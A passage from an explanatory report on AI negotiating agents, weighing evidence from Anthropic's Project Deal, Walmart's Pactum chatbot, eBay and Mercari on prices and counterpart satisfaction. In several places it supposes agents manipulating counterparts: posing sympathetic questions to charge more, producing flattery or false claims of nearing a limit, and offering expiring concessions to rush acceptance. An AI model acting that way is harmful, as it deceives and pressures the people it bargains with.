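A better control would be an adviser that conducts the same interviews and then returns the original agreement in clearer words. If satisfaction rose just as much, the new terms would not be the reason. The result would be close to a same-terms effect and would still leave nobody worse off. The adviser in the experiment worked for both sides and claimed nothing for itself. An agent working for only one side could ask equally sympathetic questions before the price was settled, as the prompt for Therapist 2.0 recommends, and use the answers to charge more.

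### The experiment that is missing

To test the worry directly, researchers would have to vary an AI agent's concessions at random, have it bargain with people for real money, and measure people's share of the surplus and their satisfaction. Recent preprints on AI negotiation include no such experiment with a language model, although one may exist elsewhere. Experiments with older agents come closest, but Mell and colleagues mainly followed up on people's willingness to deceive, and *Fixed-pie Lie in Action* tested a lie about preferences rather than a retreat from a high price.

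The bicycle example could be run as an experiment, with each buyer randomly assigned to an agent that follows course A, B or C. The experimenter can fix the agent's offers but not the price at which buyers accept, since an impatient buyer might pay 960. A fair comparison between agents therefore includes everyone assigned to each one, even those whose talks failed. To keep the price the same in courses A and C, the experimenter would have to prevent buyers in course C from accepting until the agent had finished conceding.

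Language models make such an experiment easier to run. Vaccaro and Curhan point out that an AI agent can keep the same manner from one negotiation to the next, whereas people tire and react to their opponents. Each negotiation also needs only one paid participant. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, satisfaction scores had a standard deviation of about 1.67 points. If scores varied as much here, the number of buyers needed per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points would be roughly

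16 × (1.67 / 0.3)² ≈ 500.

Three groups would then require about 1,500 people. Paying each of them 6 dollars, the most that Yang and Nyarko offered a participant, would cost about 9,000 dollars.

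## Evidence from trades in real goods

Agents have bargained over things that people own and use, though nobody set up those trades to study concessions. These trades show how bargaining affects prices when the goods matter to somebody, but they provide less evidence about satisfaction because the people who keep the records rarely ask about it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked about satisfaction when it ran a small marketplace for its employees in December 2025.

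### A market in which only the agents bargained

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat channel without consulting anyone.

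Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable models of the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one copy was real, an all-Opus market with 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and people later met to hand over the goods. Participants rated the deals in all four copies before they learned which one was real, so those who rated the trades in which Haiku agents did badly did not know that nobody would carry them out.

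| | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price as seller, same item | 2.68 dollars higher | .030 |
| Price as buyer, same item | 2.45 dollars lower | .015 |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | .001 |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | .378 |
| Fairness of deals (1 to 7, with 4 as even) | 4.05 against 4.06 | not given |
| Market that people ranked higher | 17 chose Opus, 11 chose Haiku | .345 |

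The median price was 12 dollars, so the stronger model gained about a fifth of a typical price on either side of a sale. These gains can't be explained by people with Opus owning nicer things, because the comparison is between sales of the same item in different markets. However, the agents chose their own trades, and Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising partners.

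A broken folding bicycle shows how large the difference could be. A Haiku agent sold it for 38 dollars, while an Opus agent acting for the same owner sold it to the same buyer for 65 dollars. The Opus agent asked for about 75 dollars, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they split the difference. The buyer's agent had weakened its position by saying at the start that it could spend up to 100 dollars. With Haiku, the owner would have received 27 dollars less. That gap is ten times the average, so few owners lost nearly as much.

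The survey was too small to establish Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. If that conclusion is correct, this would be a case of insensitivity, in which worse terms do not affect satisfaction. But the satisfaction estimate and its p-value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.7 points. The upper end is almost as large as the improvement from Yang and Nyarko's AI adviser, so people with Opus may have been noticeably more satisfied.

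The rankings, which come from the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, are just as inconclusive. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of them had preferred the same model. Even if 70 per cent of such people preferred their Opus results, a group of 28 would include 20 or more of them only about half the time.

The fairness scores are closer together, but the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, a model that charged too much as a seller and paid too little as a buyer could average about 4. The rankings covered everything a person had bought and sold, so someone might reasonably have preferred a market where they paid two dollars more but got a book they wanted.

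The weak response is more surprising because survey participants saw the results of all four markets and could have compared what the same item sold for in each. Most negotiators never get such a comparison, and Novemsky and Schweitzer found that another person's price could change how people felt about their own. But each participant had about 23 deals to look through on average across the four markets, and may not have checked them closely.

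The result therefore shows at most that satisfaction was insensitive to outcome, and it concerns a different group from the one in the original worry. The people who lost out were represented by weaker agents and took no part in the bargaining, so they never experienced talking an opponent down. Anthropic varied the model but left the pattern of concessions to the agents, so the experiment cannot show whether staged concessions would have pleased anyone.

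The participants' own instructions come closest to a test of tactics. Some people told their agents to bargain aggressively, and one asked for low opening offers. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average than other buyers, but the difference was not significant. The uncertainty range includes a saving of about 3 dollars, more than Opus saved as a buyer. Participants chose their own instructions, so the comparison was not randomised. Prompts made a clear difference in the MIT competition, where entrants had time to refine them.

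A firm cannot count on a more capable model to win it a good share of the gains either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one comparison between OpenAI models, replacing the buyer's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share of the surplus from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent, which agrees with Project Deal. The pattern did not hold between companies, and Alibaba's highly capable flagship kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models. More capable models did protect against outright losses. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

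### Walmart's suppliers

Some of Walmart's suppliers negotiate directly with a chatbot, which brings them closer to the counterparts in the original worry. Walmart first tried the chatbot, made by Pactum, in Canada with suppliers of things it uses but does not sell, such as shopping carts. These contracts had been too small for its buyers to negotiate. According to ASCM, a supply-chain association, the chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers, against a goal of 20 per cent. Walmart saved 1.5 per cent.

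Later figures are higher. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* cites an agreement rate of 68 per cent and average savings of 3 per cent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* puts the savings at 7 to 10 per cent after Walmart extended the chatbot to larger suppliers and more countries. The contracts changed too, so the increase does not show that the chatbot bargained harder.

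The suppliers seem fairly content. Nearly three in four told Walmart that they preferred the chatbot to a person. MIT Sloan Management Review reports surveys in which 67 per cent found the system easy to use and 83 per cent liked being able to make a counteroffer. Pactum reports that 83 per cent found the chatbot easy to use, so one of the accounts may have matched the figure to the wrong question.

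A satisfied supplier and a saving for Walmart do not necessarily confirm what people fear, because the survey questions concern the software and the chance to bargain. A supplier could like both while resenting the price. Walmart had previously offered most of these suppliers standard terms that they could only accept or refuse, so any chance to make a counteroffer was an improvement.

None of these accounts measures what the suppliers gave up. Walmart's saving is a poor substitute, because suppliers got something in return, such as earlier payment, better conditions for ending the contract, or a chance to sell more. Suppose a supplier cuts the price of a 100,000-dollar contract by 3 per cent and Walmart pays the remaining 97,000 dollars 50 days sooner. If the supplier borrows at 10 per cent a year, the earlier payment is worth

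97,000 × 0.10 × 50/365 ≈ 1,330 dollars,

which is less than half of the 3,000 it gave up. A supplier that borrows at 25 per cent gains about 3,320 dollars and comes out ahead. Walmart reports the same 3 per cent saving in both cases.

Much of the missing information probably exists. Pactum's *Capture savings* says clients set rules and limits before negotiations start, and the system records every offer and counteroffer. Comparing the chatbot's first offer with the limit its client set would show how much room the chatbot had from the start. To work out the supplier's share of the surplus, a researcher would also need the lowest price the supplier would have accepted.

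The supplier surveys may also be out of date. MIT Sloan Management Review describes negotiating tools that chose among trade-offs fixed in advance. Liang and Xu write that Walmart now uses Pactum's language-model agents with thousands of suppliers. They cite Van Hoek and colleagues (2022) in warning that automation can spread systematic errors, as well as gains, across many contracts. A model that writes its own replies can generate flattery or a claim that it is near its limit, and nobody has published ratings from suppliers who have dealt with Walmart's language-model agents.

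### Concessions on eBay

Online haggling between people leaves a much larger record. On eBay, a seller can post a price and invite offers, and the two sides take turns proposing prices. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2018; final version 2020), Backus, Blake and colleagues analysed about 25 million of these exchanges over items listed in 2012 and 2013, when each side could make up to three offers. About 45 per cent ended in agreement, at an average of 73 per cent of the posted price.

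Backus and colleagues measured each concession as a fraction of the gap between the two sides. For a seller,

concession = (seller's last price − new price) / (seller's last price − buyer's offer).

After the buyer offered 55 dollars for the folding bicycle, the selling agent lowered its price from 75 to 65 dollars. This closed 10 of the 20 dollars between its old price and the offer, so its concession was one half. A seller who repeats the old price scores 0, and one who accepts the buyer's offer scores 1.

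On this measure, larger concessions tend to draw larger ones in return, a pattern that Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, call reciprocal gradualism. Sellers accepted 33 per cent of first offers, countered 27 per cent, and declined 40 per cent. Send and Serena (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, found that sellers who countered repeated their full asking price only 1.3 per cent of the time. So sellers conceded something in response to roughly 60 per cent of first offers. Buyers sometimes conceded without getting anything in return, since 37 per cent of those whose first offer was declined made another.

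Send and Serena found that sellers were most likely to repeat their price when the buyer's offer was either very low or close to the asking price, so sellers did not simply repay generosity. A very low offer may annoy a seller, as extreme demands did in some of the laboratory experiments, while a high one suggests that the buyer will pay the full price.

The eBay records also can't show that one concession causes another. A buyer who badly wants an item and a seller who is keen to sell it can both concede a lot, so their concessions will rise together even if neither feels obliged to reciprocate. Similarly, 9.6 per cent of exchanges with an insistent seller ended in agreement, compared with 32.3 per cent of the others, but insistent sellers may also differ from other sellers in other ways.

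The preference for splitting the difference gives sellers a clearer reason to stage a concession. An offer exactly halfway between the last two was 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted than its generosity alone would predict. People even accepted such offers more often than slightly better ones. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found the same preference in seven settings, including insurance claims and rickshaw fares. But the two sides choose the numbers that determine the midpoint. If a buyer offers 60 for an item listed at 100, the midpoint is 80. If the seller lists it at 120, the same offer makes the midpoint 90. The buyer then pays 10 more but sees the seller come down by 30 instead of 20.

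Backus and Tadelis remark that a bargainer would do well to "engineer extreme reference points". Sellers on eBay may already do so, since in nearly every category, items open to offers have much higher posted prices than items sold at a fixed price. But sellers also tend to invite offers on unusual things, such as antiques, so the difference in price could reflect the goods. A high posted price may also deter a buyer from making an offer at all.

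Software trained on these exchanges learned to take advantage of generous buyers. Green and Plunkett's *The Science of the Deal* (2022) describes an agent that practised bargaining on eBay data and, as a buyer, opened lower and bargained for longer than people do. According to Send and Serena, the trained sellers sold more items at higher prices than human sellers and were especially tough after a generous first offer, which they treated as a sign of how much the buyer would pay. Such an agent has no reason to repay a concession unless doing so earns it more, although people bargaining with it might repay its concessions.

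### Why the records leave out satisfaction

Chris Voss, a former FBI negotiator whose teaching helped inspire Pactum's founder, advises against splitting the difference partly because it can leave both sides dissatisfied, according to Fortune (2021). The eBay records show that people often accept the midpoint, but they can do so without being pleased, so the records don't show whether Voss is right.

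To complete a sale, a marketplace needs to know who bought what and at what price, but not whether the buyer felt well treated in the bargaining. The closest measure of this in the eBay data is each seller's feedback score, which averages 99.4 per cent positive, so better bargaining could hardly raise it. The score also combines a seller's transactions over time, mixing complaints about late parcels with resentment over prices. It excludes buyers who failed to agree a price, because they have no purchase to rate.

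Researchers cannot easily add a question about satisfaction later. The files available from NBER's *Best Offer bargaining dataset* do not identify the buyers or sellers, so nobody outside eBay could contact them. The files also lack reservation prices. eBay could measure satisfaction by asking a random sample of buyers one question after each negotiation, including the failed ones. A firm that uses negotiating agents could do the same, but it would then hold evidence that its counterparts were unhappy, or that they were happy for bad reasons.

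### Looking for other prices

A buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit can still find out what other sellers charge. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (Kuno, 2026) studied how this affects bargaining on Mercari, a Japanese marketplace, using 12,451 listings for one model of used iPhone. Buyers could keep looking for another phone while they haggled, and even after the seller accepted their offer. In 37 per cent of the cases where a seller accepted an offer, the buyer who made it did not complete the purchase.

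Kuno built a model of this market and simulated what would happen if buyers had to stop searching once they began to bargain. Sellers would no longer lose time on buyers who withdrew, and would raise their posted prices by an average of 281 yen, or about 2 per cent. Sellers would gain 267 yen on average and buyers would lose 195, so the freedom to search protects buyers only modestly in the model. Buyers who valued the phone least would lose 61 yen, while those who valued it most would lose 325.

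These amounts are rough. The model estimates that a quarter of buyers valued the phone at more than 52,000 yen, though it usually sold for about 14,000. More importantly for staged concessions, the model assumes that buyers and sellers know what the phone is worth to each other. Nobody in the model can mislead a buyer about the seller's limit, so the model may underestimate how much an outside price would help a buyer who could be misled.

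Sellers on Mercari also reward buyers who stop looking for other deals. At the same discount, an offer was 27 percentage points more likely to succeed if the buyer promised to pay immediately. Each buyer therefore has a reason to make the promise, even though buyers as a whole would be worse off if none of them could look elsewhere. A negotiating agent could exploit this by offering a concession that expires unless the counterpart accepts at once.

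The value of an outside quote depends on whether the buyer could really buy at that price. In the earlier example of the seller who opens at 1,100 and closes at 820, suppose the buyer finds an equally good bicycle for 780. The buyer should then refuse to pay more than 780, so a staged concession can cost them at most 20 more than a firm price of 760. If the buyer finds only another seller asking 1,050, the quote may hurt them by making 820 look even more like a bargain.

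Alternatives help whichever side has them. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 because several buyers wanted it, while a Haiku agent that asked $40 sold the same stone for $35. Send and Serena found that eBay sellers were more likely to insist on their price when bargaining with several buyers at once. Walmart has invited as many as 150 suppliers to bid against one another in a single online auction. A small supplier that depends on Walmart has far fewer other customers to turn to, so comparing offers gives it little protection.
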